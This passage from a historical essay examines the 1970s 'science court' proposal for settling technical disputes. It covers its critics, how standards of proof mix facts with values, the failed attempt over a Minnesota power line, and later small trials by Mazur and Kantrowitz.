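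But people settle lawsuits largely because a court can make them pay. Field acknowledges that someone who benefits from the status quo has little reason to bargain until he faces a possible loss, and that a procedure without coercive power may be less effective as a result. A science court could only declare that such a person's facts were inadequate. Field thinks this power may be critical, though a company with a product on the market might keep selling it for years despite the declaration.

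Sofaer's objection also still applies to one part of the design. The procedure encouraged a case manager to expose his opponent's errors but gave him no reason to disclose his own if his opponent missed them. Three alert judges might notice such an error. A scientist writing up his own work for colleagues has at least some reason to disclose his errors first, because his colleagues will think less of him if they find them later.

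### The authority of a verdict

Barry Commoner, the biologist who chaired the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, told *Science* in the summer of 1976 that the plan was "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science". At Leesburg, people asked whether a little-known scientist could ever challenge the pronouncements of a supreme court of science. Nelkin worried that even if the judges wrote carefully, readers would treat their findings as definitive and overlook the qualifications. Jurs reports comparisons with George Orwell's *1984* and a fear that researchers who held the minority view would lose their funding.

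Kantrowitz and Mazur had meant the procedure to do the opposite, and its findings were provisional. Kantrowitz also thought the existing authorities deserved more suspicion than they got. In a 1995 article that Field quotes, he wrote that science had "lost its independence". His example was Frank Press, who as president of the National Academy of Sciences had called raising money for basic research the most important thing he could do. Kantrowitz saw a serious conflict in this because the government relied on the same academy for facts.

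This is a good answer to Commoner. A panel that cannot punish anyone, and whose members both sides have approved, is hard to call a tyranny. A committee that meets in private and publishes one agreed statement is closer to what he feared. Nelkin's complaint about lost qualifications applies to every scientific report. A newspaper could print only the highest figure in the Academy's range for radiation deaths as easily as it could misreport a science court.

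The worry about minorities is more serious, because the protection for dissenters works during the hearing and weakens afterwards. Once a finding has presumptive validity, a dissenter needs new evidence to overturn it. Suppose a panel in 1970 had found no adequate basis for linking low doses of radiation to lung cancer. A researcher who read the 17 cases among the bomb survivors as a warning would have needed a grant to follow the survivors for longer, and the people reviewing his application would have had the finding in front of them. The rules allowed the judges to recommend the research, but if they did not, he would be worse off than if no court had met. He also could not overturn the finding with only a better reading of the old data, unless that counted as "new evidence".

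### Whether officials lacked facts at all

Apart from his objection to the procedure, Casper thought the task force had wrongly assumed that the people then making decisions could not weigh scientific facts, even for decisions that needed no technical background. He argued that if the public took part in these debates early enough, it would not need scientific judges to decide on its behalf. He also thought facts should not be separated from other considerations, even if they could be, because those considerations are what make an issue important. He considered a body that ruled on the facts alone "just the reverse" of what was needed. In 1976, the journal *Environmental Science & Technology* titled its article on the subject "Science Court: An Idea in Search of a Need".

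Mazur remembered the period differently. In a passage Field quotes, he recalls the *New York Times* carrying an advertisement in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power, and on another day one in which hundreds supported it. To the public, himself included, technical experts seemed no more reliable than psychiatric witnesses in a courtroom. A senator who had heard both Gofman's and Bond's estimates needed technical help that no amount of early public involvement would have provided.

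Which of them is right depends on the dispute. One test is whether anybody would change sides if every technical claim were settled. If fluorocarbons turned out not to affect the ozone layer, the case for banning them would collapse, and most of the people calling for a ban would presumably stop. That decision needed a ruling on the chemistry. In the dispute over the radiation limit, settling the coefficient would not have ended the argument over the rule itself. In other disputes the technical question is hardly more than a pretext. Casper became closely familiar with one of these, over a power line in Minnesota.

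Casper also had reason to worry that newspapers would cover a public hearing with advocates and judges. If the technical part of a mixed decision got such a hearing and the political part did not, people might come to think that the technical part was the whole decision. The task force's rule against recommending policy limited what the judges could write, but it could not prevent that impression.

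### Standards of proof

In 1993 the journal *RISK* published a symposium on the science court, with papers by Kantrowitz, Mazur, Jasanoff and others. Field's introduction, *The Science Court Is Dead; Long Live the Science Court*, acknowledged that "the marketplace for social innovation" had largely rejected the idea. *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, by the University of California philosopher Carl Cranor (1993), made the most useful new argument. Callen had said that facts and values were hard to separate, but he had not shown exactly where they joined. Cranor found one such place in the rule scientists use to decide when the evidence is good enough.

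A standard of proof is the amount of evidence needed to accept a claim. Under any standard, people can wrongly judge a harmless substance harmful, which is a false positive, or wrongly clear a harmful one, which is a false negative. With the same data, changing the standard to reduce one kind of mistake increases the other.

Suppose that 10 per cent of a laboratory's rats normally develop a certain tumour. Researchers feed a dye to 50 of these rats and find eight tumours, when they would expect five if the dye were harmless. Chance alone would produce eight or more in about 12 out of every 100 such experiments. By convention, scientists usually call a result significant only if chance would produce it less than five times in 100, which in this experiment would take at least ten tumours. But a dye that doubled the tumour rate would produce fewer than ten tumours in 44 experiments out of 100,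 so the test would often miss it.

Now suppose that a government tests 1,000 dyes in this way and bans those that fail, and that 900 of them are harmless while 100 double the tumour rate. The results depend on how many tumours it takes to condemn a dye:

| Tumours needed for a ban | Harmless dyes banned (of 900) | Harmful dyes left on sale (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 44 |
| 8 | 110 | 19 |
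| 7 | 207 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from ten tumours to seven removes 34 more harmful dyes from the shops, along with 185 more harmless ones. The change hurts the manufacturers of those 185 dyes and their customers, while keeping the threshold at ten hurts the people who eat the 34. The statistics in the table cannot settle which policy is better. Yet a panel that applies the usual convention has already chosen the threshold of ten, and its report on the dye with eight tumours will state, as a finding of fact, that the evidence does not show that the dye causes cancer.

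Lawyers openly choose who must prove a claim and to what standard. Cranor uses the insanity defence as an example. One jurisdiction might require a defendant to show that he was more probably insane than not, while another might require him to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. Elsewhere, once he raises the question, the prosecutor might have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was sane. He can therefore be convicted in one place and acquitted in another on the same psychiatric evidence. Scientists also have conventions for how much proof a claim needs, but these developed to keep false claims from being accepted. Missing a real effect does little harm in research, because somebody will probably find it later, but people exposed to a toxic substance may be harmed before then.

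Cranor goes further and equates the five-in-100 convention roughly with proof beyond a reasonable doubt. That seems too strong. With the ten-tumour rule above, the government would ban 78 dyes, and only 56 of them, or 72 per cent, would really be harmful, which is too low a proportion to justify a criminal conviction. The proportion would be higher or lower with a different mix of harmful and harmless dyes, because the convention does not measure how likely a claim is to be true. But Cranor's argument needs only that the convention guards much more carefully against banning harmless dyes than against missing harmful ones, and in this example the error rates are 2.5 and 44 per cent.

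Who benefits from a strict standard of proof depends on the law. Many American statutes left a substance on the market until an agency showed that it posed a risk, so a finding of "not shown" usually kept it there. In a few cases the same finding could keep a substance off the market. Cranor noted that some scientists wanted much stronger evidence than usual before calling a substance a human carcinogen: good studies of exposed people, good studies in several animal species at comparable doses, and several positive short-term tests. At the time, California listed only about 30 substances as known human carcinogens, and he thought some of those might not meet this standard. Kantrowitz had said that a science court should not hesitate to report that the evidence for a view was inadequate. Cranor agreed, but feared that the public would take "not shown to cause cancer" to mean "safe".

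The task force could offer one defence, that it expected the judges to attach probabilities and margins of error to their findings. They could then report the eight tumours and the error rates without saying whether the result was positive. Cranor considered this kind of reporting and doubted that anyone but a small class of experts would understand it. He may have underestimated officials, since the table above is not hard to read. A science court that published a similar table would leave the choice of row to the people accountable for it.

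Or a legislature could fix the standard before the hearing, as it does for juries. American law already allowed something similar. In a 1980 case that Field cites, the Supreme Court held that an agency interpreting data on carcinogens could use conservative assumptions and risk "error on the side of overprotection", as long as reputable scientific thought supported them. Field writes that "facts are not negotiable, but presumptions are." Judges under such an instruction would find facts for a purpose that someone else had chosen.

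Neither remedy removes all the choices in assessing a carcinogen, and Cranor lists several others. Assessors must decide how to weigh studies that found an effect against studies that did not, and what to make of a positive result when the people studied were exposed by a different route from the people at risk. The hardest choice is how to estimate the risk to people at low doses from tumours in heavily dosed animals. Opposing scientists might agree on little beyond the tumour counts, and a court that insisted on unanimity would then have to report no agreed evidence of the risk to people. A table with a row for every combination of these choices would soon become unreadable, as Cranor feared.

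He wanted people to debate data, standards of evidence and policies together, with each side explicit about all three. He also thought that hearings would slow down agencies that were already too slow, and he would have kept science courts out of routine regulation. He had examined only toxic substances, however, and he allowed that a science court might suit special inquiries into less unsettled subjects. He does not discuss one drawback of debating everything together, which is that anyone who dislikes the policy can attack the data instead, as the experts had been doing when Kantrowitz first complained.

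### Negotiation instead of a ruling

Jasanoff, who taught science policy at Cornell, drew a different conclusion from the same difficulty. She argued that scientific claims are to a large extent "socially constructed", meaning that observations usually allow more than one reading and scientists settle on one through negotiation and compromise within their disciplines. A determined opponent can undo the settlement by exposing the assumptions behind it. People seldom have much reason to do this in ordinary research, but in regulation they have money or principles at stake, deadlines are short and methods are in dispute, so claims are easily undermined. Because an adversarial hearing appoints somebody to undermine them, she expected agencies to get further by negotiating. Nancy Abrams and R. Stephen Berry had already recommended mediation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1977.

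She tested the expectation on four American cases. One was a court-like board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convened on the sweetener aspartame. She judged that the board was good at exposing disagreements but poor at guiding policy.

Another case concerned sulfites, which restaurants and food companies used to keep food from discolouring. Doctors had reported acute allergic reactions, some of them fatal. The FDA hired a federation of biological societies to review the evidence, and the federation's expert panel drafted a report recommending warning labels. The panel then heard from consumer groups, the food industry and researchers at a public meeting. It still found sulfites safe for most people, but it decided that labels would not protect sensitive people and advised banning some uses, notably on fresh produce in salad bars. The FDA followed the advice and met no serious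 opposition.

The EPA's reviews of its standard for ozone in city air allow a comparison within one agency. In the late 1970s, its scientific advisers criticized the data behind a proposed standard. The agency turned to a more sympathetic committee and claimed that some questions, such as what counts as an "adverse health effect", were policy matters outside the advisers' role. It faced a lawsuit and considerable criticism. At the next review, it let the advisers discuss those borderline questions and meet its staff at least twice. It won their support, including for a method of estimating risk that the earlier panel had disliked.

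Her last case was Alar, a chemical that regulates plant growth. EPA staff concluded from animal studies that it posed a significant cancer risk and should come off the market quickly. A panel of outside scientists, acting much like judges, found all the studies too flawed for the purpose. The agency asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for new studies, which apparently confirmed the danger. By then an environmental group had published its own alarming estimate of the risk, based partly on the studies the panel had rejected, and Uniroyal withdrew the product under pressure from consumers.

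The cases fit Jasanoff's expectation but are weak evidence for it, because there are only four and they differ in much besides procedure. Sulfites had killed identifiable people soon after a meal, and such deaths are easier to agree about than a small rise in cancer decades later. Jasanoff acknowledges that the EPA had better methods by the time of its second ozone review. In the Alar case the two sides were an agency and its own advisers, with no case managers, no list of agreed statements and no mediation, so we can learn little from it about the task force's design.

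She too measured success by whether people accepted the result, and by that measure the Alar panel failed. Whether it read the evidence correctly is less clear. It may well have been right that the first studies were too poor to use, and its objection led to better ones. But Alar stayed on sale while Uniroyal did the new studies, which is the consequence of error that Cranor had in mind.

The task force's procedure included negotiation, with the advocates going through mediation before and after the hearing. Kantrowitz wanted judges to rule on the remaining disagreements or report that nobody could, while Jasanoff wanted the experts, the agency and other interested people to keep talking until they reached an answer they could all support. Field acknowledges that some people will object that agreement cannot make a proposition true, but he sees a place for negotiation when the facts are unknown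 and better evidence would cost too much or come too late.

Jasanoff wanted scientists to remain distinct from policy-makers. She thought that an expert panel's main function in American regulation was to certify that the science was legitimate, and that it could do this only while it looked independent of politics. This is in tension with the rest of her advice, because a panel that had worked out an answer with the agency would then vouch for that answer as sound science, and outsiders could not easily tell which parts came from the evidence and which from the bargaining.

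## The Minnesota power line and why no science court was set up

Much of the published criticism came too late to stop the experiment the task force wanted. In the months after the Leesburg meeting, the experiment's supporters seemed to be succeeding. Even the anthropologist Margaret Mead, who according to Mazur arrived there as the proposal's most famous critic, ended up endorsing a trial.

### Washington loses interest

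In October 1976 the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the science policies of the two presidential candidates, Gerald Ford and Jimmy Carter. Kantrowitz counted both as supporters of a science court in principle, and Jurs does too. But Carter was vaguer in the words Jurs quotes. He saw a need for "objective evaluations of scientific evidence", which a supporter of ordinary advisory committees could also have said. Ford's commitment was firmer, since the task force had worked for his White House.

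The *New York Times* reported the 28 scientific leaders' endorsement of the science court on 2 January 1977. Two weeks later *Business Week* reported that the National Science Foundation was preparing to accept bids to run one. Kantrowitz had called the lack of this funding the last obstacle. Carter took office three days after the *Business Week* report.

The new administration never announced that it was dropping the trial. Mazur remembers the new White House as "not hostile" to the idea but busy with other priorities, and Jurs writes that its commitment faded without comment. Since no official had to give a reason, the explanations have come from the proposal's supporters and critics, usually years later.

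The idea came up again in national politics in 1980, when Ronald Reagan, the Republican nominee, had to take a position on it. According to Jurs, he favoured discussing controversial science in public, which a president could do without appointing judges. By then the only serious attempt to hold a science court, in Minnesota, had failed.

### A line across the farms

Two power cooperatives, the Cooperative Power Association and the United Power Association, supplied the local cooperatives that sold electricity in about two-thirds of Minnesota. In the early 1970s they decided to buy power from a station planned beside a coal mine near Underwood, North Dakota, and bring it east as direct current at 400,000 volts. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy* describes a line more than 400 miles long, with about 170 miles in Minnesota, on towers 180 feet high. At four towers to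 the mile, Minnesota would have roughly 680 towers.

*US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a November 1978 news page in Physics Today that also covered the science court, reports that federal agencies refused to let the line follow the interstate highways because it would be "unsightly", and that state agencies ruled out wildlife areas. The cooperatives then proposed routes that in places cut diagonally across cultivated fields.

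Their consultants had scored each kind of land by how strongly the line ought to avoid it. Paul Wellstone, a political scientist at Carleton College in Minnesota who interviewed many of the farmers, described the scores in *Paul Wellstone reads from and discusses his book "Powerline"* (1981), a WFMT radio conversation with Studs Terkel. A highway scored five, an airport four, a fair-sized town three and farmland zero. The study also had plain mistakes, such as naming strawberries as the main export of Pope County, a farming county whose residents knew this was wrong. A hearing on the facts would have caught that mistake. It would have had much more trouble with farmland's score of zero, because that was a judgment about whose land matters, even though it looked like a measurement.

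The cooperatives had been planning the line since 1969. In June 1974 a young farmer named Jim Nelson found out by accident that it would cross his land. That summer and autumn his neighbours began to fill county hearings. They did not want large, ugly structures on land they had farmed for years. They said that the cooperatives had overstated the need for electricity, that the towers would get in the way of irrigation, and that the wires would make it dangerous to spray crops from the air. Some also feared that ozone, charged particles in the air, or electric shocks under the line would harm them or their animals.

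The cooperatives had earlier asked to be exempt from a new state law on the siting of power lines. But Pope County attached so many conditions to its permit that they stopped seeking county approval and asked the state to take over under that law. The Minnesota Environmental Quality Council held about a year of hearings. At one of them, officials went through the possible routes segment by segment and asked for testimony on each. The farmers sat in silence until Nelson stood up and said that they opposed every route and would not ask the state to put the line on a neighbour's land.

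In June 1976 the state approved the project. The council had considered the claims of harm to health and rejected them. Wellstone, who sided with the farmers, thought the outcome had been settled from the start and that the state had never looked carefully at whether anybody needed the line. Many farmers agreed, and the governor would soon ask them to trust another hearing.

When surveyors arrived, farmers chased them off. The sheriff of Stearns County refused to enforce the state's decision in a way he thought would get his neighbours hurt. By late November, officers had made the first arrests of farmers for contempt of court, according to Minnesota Public Radio's *Power Lines* (1976).

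### The governor's offer

Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976. His assistant Ronnie Brooks worked on the dispute and represented him on the state's environmental board (*Interview with Ronnie Brooks, Minnesota Powerline Oral History Project*, Minnesota Digital Library). The governor's staff identified three complaints from legislative hearings in early 1977: farmers thought the payments for their land were too low, doubted that the cooperatives had followed the law in choosing the route, and feared for their health and safety. The staff left payment and procedure to the courts and the legislature. In March 1977, Perpich publicly proposed a science court to address health and safety.

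In some ways the question suited the task force's rules. Whether the air and the electric field under a 400,000-volt line harm farmers or cattle is a matter of fact, and one scientist on each side could probably have presented the evidence. But the task force had designed its procedure for an agency that still had a decision to make, and the state had made its decision nine months earlier. If the judges had found a danger, someone would have had to reopen the permit.

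The Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation both said they were willing to fund a science court. A preliminary grant brought in a mediator, who opened talks between the cooperatives and the line's opponents but never got them to agree to a hearing.

The cooperatives, like Governor Perpich, wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to also consider eminent domain (the power to take private land for public use), whether the line was needed, where else it could go, and how it would affect farming. They also wanted Perpich to be the judge instead of the scientists.

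That last demand would have removed what made the proposal a science court, because one politician would have judged the facts, weighed the values and made the decision. But if the farmers were going to argue their case again, they had good reason to argue it in front of someone who could act on it. A science court's report would have had no legal standing, as *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980) points out, and would only have advised whoever convened it.

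The cooperatives had good reason to limit the subject to health. The council had already decided that question in their favor, and they risked losing their permit if the other questions were argued.

Meanwhile the project went ahead. On 30 September 1977 the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled that construction could proceed. In November the *Minneapolis Tribune* covered a report on the line under the headline "Power-line Hazards Unproven", and a panel of judges might well have concluded something similar. In December a special issue of the protesters' newsletter, *Hold That Line*, called for a halt to construction and for a science court, so at least some opponents still wanted a hearing. For the cooperatives, a halt meant delaying a line that the court had just cleared. Without a halt, the towers might have been standing before the judges reported on their risks. The *Minneapolis Star* ran a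 cartoon suggesting that the two sides settle the matter by a tractor pull.

In January 1978 Perpich authorised sending up to 175 state troopers to Pope County, where protesters sprayed some of them with ammonium fertiliser. Workers finished the first tower on 2 March, and twelve days later gunfire injured a guard at an assembly yard. That spring Perpich rejected both the wider agenda and the role of judge, which ended the plan for a science court. The line began commercial operation in August 1979. Between 1978 and 1983, vandals toppled sixteen towers and shot out at least 9,500 insulators.

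### Whether the farmers cared about health

Casper, the physicist who had attacked the task force's plan in 1976, taught at Carleton with Wellstone. In August 1978 they published their account of the dispute in the *Hastings Center Report*. From their interviews they concluded that health had never been the main reason for the protest. The farmers objected, in words quoted by *Physics Today*, to "the sacrifice of their land without their consent" for a social need that they doubted existed. A science court would have examined what Casper and Wellstone called "quite peripheral technical issues".

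Brooks disagreed. She told the magazine that health and safety were "by far, the major issues voiced". Casper and Wellstone did not deny that farmers had talked about health a great deal. They said this was because official channels, such as environmental impact statements, steered protesters towards that kind of objection, and because an uncertain threat to health is a good way to recruit people.

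Casper was not a detached observer. He ran for lieutenant governor against Perpich's ticket in the 1978 primary, alongside Alice Tripp, a Stearns County farmer who had gone to jail over the protests. Tripp (1980), in *Farmers Topple Towers*, puts their share of the vote at 20 per cent. But other evidence supports Casper's account of how the protest began. The Minnesota Historical Society's list of complaints from the 1974 county hearings is mostly about land, whether the line was needed, and farm work, and it attributes worries about health to "some opponents". Wellstone said in 1981 that the farmers had not talked much about health at the beginning but that it had since become pivotal. Brooks may well have described accurately what people were saying at the hearings of early 1977, but by then the fight was nearly three years old.

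As in the fluorocarbon dispute, the test is whether anyone would have changed sides once the technical claims were settled. A finding that the line was harmless would have reassured some families, but they would still have had 180-foot towers in their fields. A finding of serious harm might have led to the line being moved or buried, which would have given the farmers part of what they wanted, though not for their main reason.

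Kantrowitz replied that Casper and Wellstone could have their wider forum, provided that a science court dealt only with "the scientific factual basis" of the issues and kept out of values and "competing life styles". He may not have noticed how much this conceded, because one of the topics the governor kept off the agenda had a large factual part. The farmers said that the cooperatives' forecasts of electricity use were too high. The task force's definition of a scientific fact allowed claims about anticipated results, which include forecasts. Each side's case manager could have produced a projection and questioned the other's assumptions about prices and population.

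The farmers also had reason to doubt that the line was needed. In a later account of the protest, Minnesota Public Radio noted that national demand for electricity had levelled out after years of growth by the time the line went through. This does not show that the cooperatives were wrong, since demand in rural Minnesota may have differed from the national trend. But a hearing on the demand forecast would have addressed the farmers' main complaint within Kantrowitz's rules. The governor's staff sorted the dispute into payment, procedure and health, which left out whether the line was needed.

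Jurs reports that Kantrowitz also thought the procedure had only been threatened in Minnesota, not tested, while others took the case as proof that it could never work. Other supporters said that the dispute had gone too far by the time Perpich made his offer. Kantrowitz is right that the hearing itself was never tested. No advocate argued and no judge ruled, so the case provides no evidence about whether scientist-judges would reach sound findings or whether a good speaker could mislead them. But the plan also depended on opponents in a live dispute agreeing to take part, and Minnesota tested that for about a year, with a mediator and money on offer.

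### The two successes Kantrowitz claimed

Against the failure in Minnesota, Kantrowitz set two cases in which he thought the procedure, or the threat of it, had worked.

The first dispute was over routine X-ray screening for breast cancer in women under 50. In early 1977 John C. Bailar, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of the National Cancer Institute*, thought doctors needed guidelines on screening and proposed a science court to settle the dispute. No court met, but Bailar reported that "the very possibility of a science-court procedure" was enough to make the relevant medical societies agree on guidelines. Kantrowitz said the societies had changed their official recommendation.

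The evidence for this is a remark by Bailar, who made the threat himself. Guidelines did follow the proposal, but the societies may already have been moving towards agreement. Even if he was right, the case shows only that experts may settle when they expect to face public questioning, which is no evidence of how good a science court's findings would be. A guideline on who should have an X-ray is also a policy that weighs cancers found against cancers caused, so the task force's judges would have had to leave it to others.

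The second case did involve a proceeding. In spring 1977 the federal energy agency that soon became the Department of Energy had to decide which unconventional fusion reactor designs deserved more money. It already had two mainline designs, the tokamak and the mirror, which hold hot gas in a magnetic field in different ways. It wanted enough data on the best unconventional designs to compare them with those two. Officials chose an adversarial method because they believed ordinary peer review would take too long.

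For each of the eleven designs examined, advocates, who had usually helped to develop it, defended its physics and engineering, while critics tried to find its crucial weaknesses. A panel of plasma physicists, reactor specialists and a representative of the electricity industry then scored the design on confidence in the physics, confidence that engineers could develop the technology, and how desirable the finished reactor would be.

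James Decker, who chaired the steering committee, was generally pleased. He thought numerical scores forced the panel to make difficult judgments, though he considered the examination of individual issues the main result. He complained that some critics did not understand their role or took it less seriously than others did. He noticed that the participants "behaved much more like scientists than lawyers". When an advocate produced convincing evidence, the critic sometimes ended up supporting him.

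This is useful evidence on the objection that adversaries care more about winning than about the truth. It is weaker than it looks, because the agency had assigned the critics their role and they lost nothing by conceding. Gofman could not have accepted Bond's estimate so easily after years of public argument.

The proceeding also differed from the task force's design on most of the points that had caused controversy. The panel included specialists in the disputed field, whom the task force would have excluded. It scored desirability, which is partly a question of value. The dispute had eleven candidates instead of two sides, and everyone involved presumably wanted fusion research to continue. The proceeding was a demanding form of peer review, and it seems to have worked well enough as one. In the autumn of 1978 the department planned another evaluation of the most promising designs and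 would then choose one or two for further testing.

### Why nobody held one

The change of president explains the timing in Washington, and Mazur, who was there, treats it as the main cause. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the National Science Foundation was still willing to pay for a hearing in Minnesota after Carter took office. But nobody in the White House any longer wanted a test badly enough to find a case and push the parties into it.

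Mazur also blames the name, which he says got the supporters "into trouble nearly from the start". The name did attract hostile articles, but people who wanted a hearing do not seem to have minded it. The 28 scientific leaders endorsed a test after nearly a year of those articles, Perpich used the name when he made his offer, and the farmers' newsletter used it when asking for a hearing.

Kantrowitz came to think that officials had never really wanted a science court. He wrote in 1993 that politicians and scientists in Washington gave the idea "lip service" but would not help to create an institution that "might not be easy to control". Field quotes him as saying that promises were not hard to get from presidential campaigns, but that elected officials had no interest in a body that would limit their freedom to state the facts as they liked.

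He offers no document or witness for this motive, though it is plausible. Field tells a story that fits it. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that National Academy of Sciences committees advising the government were subject to a law requiring open meetings. Members of Congress introduced a bill to exempt the academy and passed it four days later. Yet Field also observes that politicians like to say science forced them into unpleasant decisions, and that a science court would have given them the best possible excuse. At least one elected official, Perpich, asked for such a court. He was ready to let scientists rule on health, but not on whether the line was needed or where it should run.

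The 1993 federal review under Vice President Gore attributed the lack of a science court to doubts about whether anybody could separate science from policy. Those doubts may be why later officials left the idea alone, but they do not explain what happened in Minnesota, where Brooks and her colleagues separated health from the rest of the dispute within a few months. The farmers did not claim that the health question was impossible to isolate. The difficulty came when they saw that the other questions were the ones they cared about, and wanted a hearing on those too.

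The explanation that best fits both Washington and Minnesota is that the science court needed willing participants and did not find them. Mazur found in his later trials that one side always had to be talked into taking part. Kantrowitz partly conceded the point when he compared his cases. He said the energy agency could simply tell its scientists how it would proceed, while the governor of Minnesota "did not have enough power to compel people". He did not propose such a power, which would have revived Commoner's charge of authoritarianism.

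Banks, who studied the Minnesota case at length, concluded that a science court could help when scientists disagreed about a narrow regulatory question, but was no longer effective once the controversy had reached the public. By that standard, it would not suit most of the public disputes that had led Kantrowitz to propose it. It would suit the dispute over fusion designs, which hardly anyone outside the field was arguing about.

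Demand for a science court had also weakened by 1993, when Mazur looked back. He thought technical disputes were reaching no better conclusions than in the 1970s but looked more orderly. Environmental groups had become established Washington lobbies, reporters went to them instead of to lone dissenters, and policy analysts no longer felt they needed a new institution. In 1976 Kantrowitz had wanted a first case in which both sides were eager to be heard. The closest example he could point to outside a government agency was the breast X-ray dispute, and according to Bailar, the prospect of a hearing led the societies in that dispute to agree without one.

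## Small trials and an FDA board, 1978–1993

From the late 1970s, several people tried parts of the procedure, but nobody tried all of it. Mazur ran the written exchange that preceded the hearing in the task force's plan, and Kantrowitz held public hearings without judges. The FDA asked three scientists to rule on a sweetener. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) held more than a hundred conferences with a panel of judges but no advocates.

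### A written exchange at Syracuse

Mazur used a dispute much like the one in Minnesota. Utilities in upstate New York wanted to build 765,000-volt power lines, and local people feared the electric and magnetic fields around the wires. Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, of the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse, were the best-known scientists opposing the lines. They had testified at the same state hearings as the experts who thought the fields harmless, but the two sides had almost no direct contact between 1974 and 1977.

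Mazur wrote to Becker and Marino and to four experts on the other side. He told them he was nonpartisan, enclosed an article about the science court and asked for help listing the facts in dispute. He was not sure a referee could do this, because the two sides were hostile and he could not make anyone cooperate. If they worded their claims so that nobody could test them, the procedure would fail before it reached a hearing. He published the results with Marino and Becker in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, a 1981 book chapter based on a 1979 article.

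Only the critics of the line produced a list. It made three claims:

1. Fields of extremely low frequency can cause biological effects in people.
2. The fields of high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects in people exposed to them.
3. Nobody can show that any effect likely to occur is harmless.

Most of the pro-line experts called these claims vague and untestable, with good reason. Refuting the first would require showing that the fields cannot affect any part of anybody, which no series of experiments could do. The second depends on what "likely" means. The third requires proof of harmlessness. Mazur illustrated the difficulty with a claim that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. Judges could reject it only with evidence on every conceivable disease. Without that evidence, their report would have to leave the question open, which might make people worry about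 apple juice.

Including a number does not always make a claim more precise. An opponent of the supersonic airliner had suggested that a science court consider whether its exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", a claim that even the smallest reduction would make true. A scientist with few resources who is fighting an established position tends to state his view in the form that is hardest to attack, and Mazur did not think that experts did this mainly to deceive.

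Mazur passed on the criticisms, and Becker and Marino rewrote the list. They claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765,000-volt line of a specified design would be more likely to differ from similar unexposed people in four respects: growth, biological stress, nervous and circulatory function, and behaviour. They gave example measures for each, such as height, blood pressure, brain-wave recordings and reaction time. An opponent could now refute a claim by comparing the two groups and finding no more difference than chance would produce.

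Two of the four experts found the new list specific enough to disagree with, and one did not comment. The fourth still thought it "almost impossible to judge". He wanted Becker and Marino to specify the field strength and length of exposure more precisely, and to name every measure they would accept, because otherwise they could respond to a negative result by proposing new measures.

His last request was important because the revised list gives 18 measures as examples but does not say how many of them must differ. If the field does nothing and a study tests all 18 by the usual five-in-100 standard, the chance that at least one will show a significant difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 per cent. (This assumes that the measures vary independently. Height and weight do not, so the real chance would be somewhat lower.) Nobody could have refuted the first version of the list. If one difference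 was enough, a study would probably have confirmed the second version even if the line was harmless. Another round of revision could have fixed this, and Mazur noted that the list ought to state the details of the study and the level of significance.

The exchange resolved one disagreement. Becker and Marino believed that one of the experts thought weak fields could not have any biological effect, but the expert told Mazur that he did not think this.

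In 1993 Mazur wrote that he ended the trial at this point because it was already clear that the factual issues could be isolated, although the pro-line side had suggested further refinements. The account he wrote with Marino and Becker shows that he could not have gone on to a hearing anyway, because the pro-line experts as a group refused to take part. One called the adversary approach "anti-science". Some feared that a hearing would lend credibility to Marino's arguments, and one worried that an untried court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences and disrupt the country's electricity supply. They may well have believed this, but they also had little to gain from a hearing, since the critics needed the attention and they did not.

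### Hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth

Kantrowitz held his first hearing in February 1983, during a term at the University of California, Berkeley. The subject was Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, built around an old chemical dump. President Carter had approved the relocation of some 700 families in 1980. Time's *Another look at Love Canal* reported later that year that a panel of doctors working for the state's governor had found no scientific evidence of "acute health effects" among the residents. Beverly Paigen, a geneticist, believed that the chemicals had made people ill, and William Havender, a biochemist, disputed this.

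According to *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, a profile of Kantrowitz in the magazine Reason, the two scientists first met several times in private to work out where they agreed and disagreed. They then questioned each other in public, concentrating on a list of disputed points on which new evidence might change their minds. Such a list is more useful than a plain list of disagreements because it shows officials which research to fund and makes it awkward for either scientist to dismiss the results later. Kantrowitz concluded that future adversaries should also prepare a list of points on which they already agreed. The task force had included that step in its procedure seven years earlier, so he seems to have left it out at Berkeley and found that he needed it.

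In May 1985 Kantrowitz held another set of hearings on the technical basis of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles, at Dartmouth College, where he now taught. Four scientists took part, including Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM and one of the plan's best-informed critics. This time the scientists drew up agreed statements. They found they agreed on a great deal and reduced many of their remaining disputes to specific questions. Kantrowitz thought these results "might transform the public debate".

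The public debate that month gave little sign of it. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that at a news conference on 30 May, Garwin called the idea that the shield would protect Americans "fantasy" and said there was "not a shred of scientific evidence" that it could be effective. The news conference was held for an appeal against missile defence by more than 700 scientists, 54 of them Nobel laureates. Hans Bethe had complained to Kantrowitz's profiler about this use of laureates in argument, recalling a congressional hearing on nuclear safety at which each side had the support of eight.

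Garwin did not necessarily contradict anything he had accepted at Dartmouth, because two physicists can agree on how powerful a laser must be to destroy a missile and still disagree about whether the whole system would work in a war. A reporter would have learned more from the list of agreed statements than from the number of signatures, but there was no news conference about the list.

Mazur says that these hearings resembled college seminars. Students, professors and members of the public came to listen, and the main rule was that nobody could argue about policy. No government decision depended on either hearing. Kantrowitz had a connection to the Dartmouth subject, because his old laboratory had developed high-powered lasers of the kind that missile defence partly relied on. Most of the praise for the result also comes from him. The trials are good evidence that opposing experts can work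 out what they disagree about when they are willing to meet, but much weaker evidence about experts who are not willing.

### Mazur's four lessons

By 1993 Mazur had drawn four lessons from his own trial and Kantrowitz's:

- Experts can separate questions of fact from questions of policy without serious trouble.
- They usually misunderstand each other's position, and when they meet they find less factual disagreement than anyone expected.
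- The few claims on which they still disagree at the end are ones that nobody can settle yet, usually because the data do not exist.
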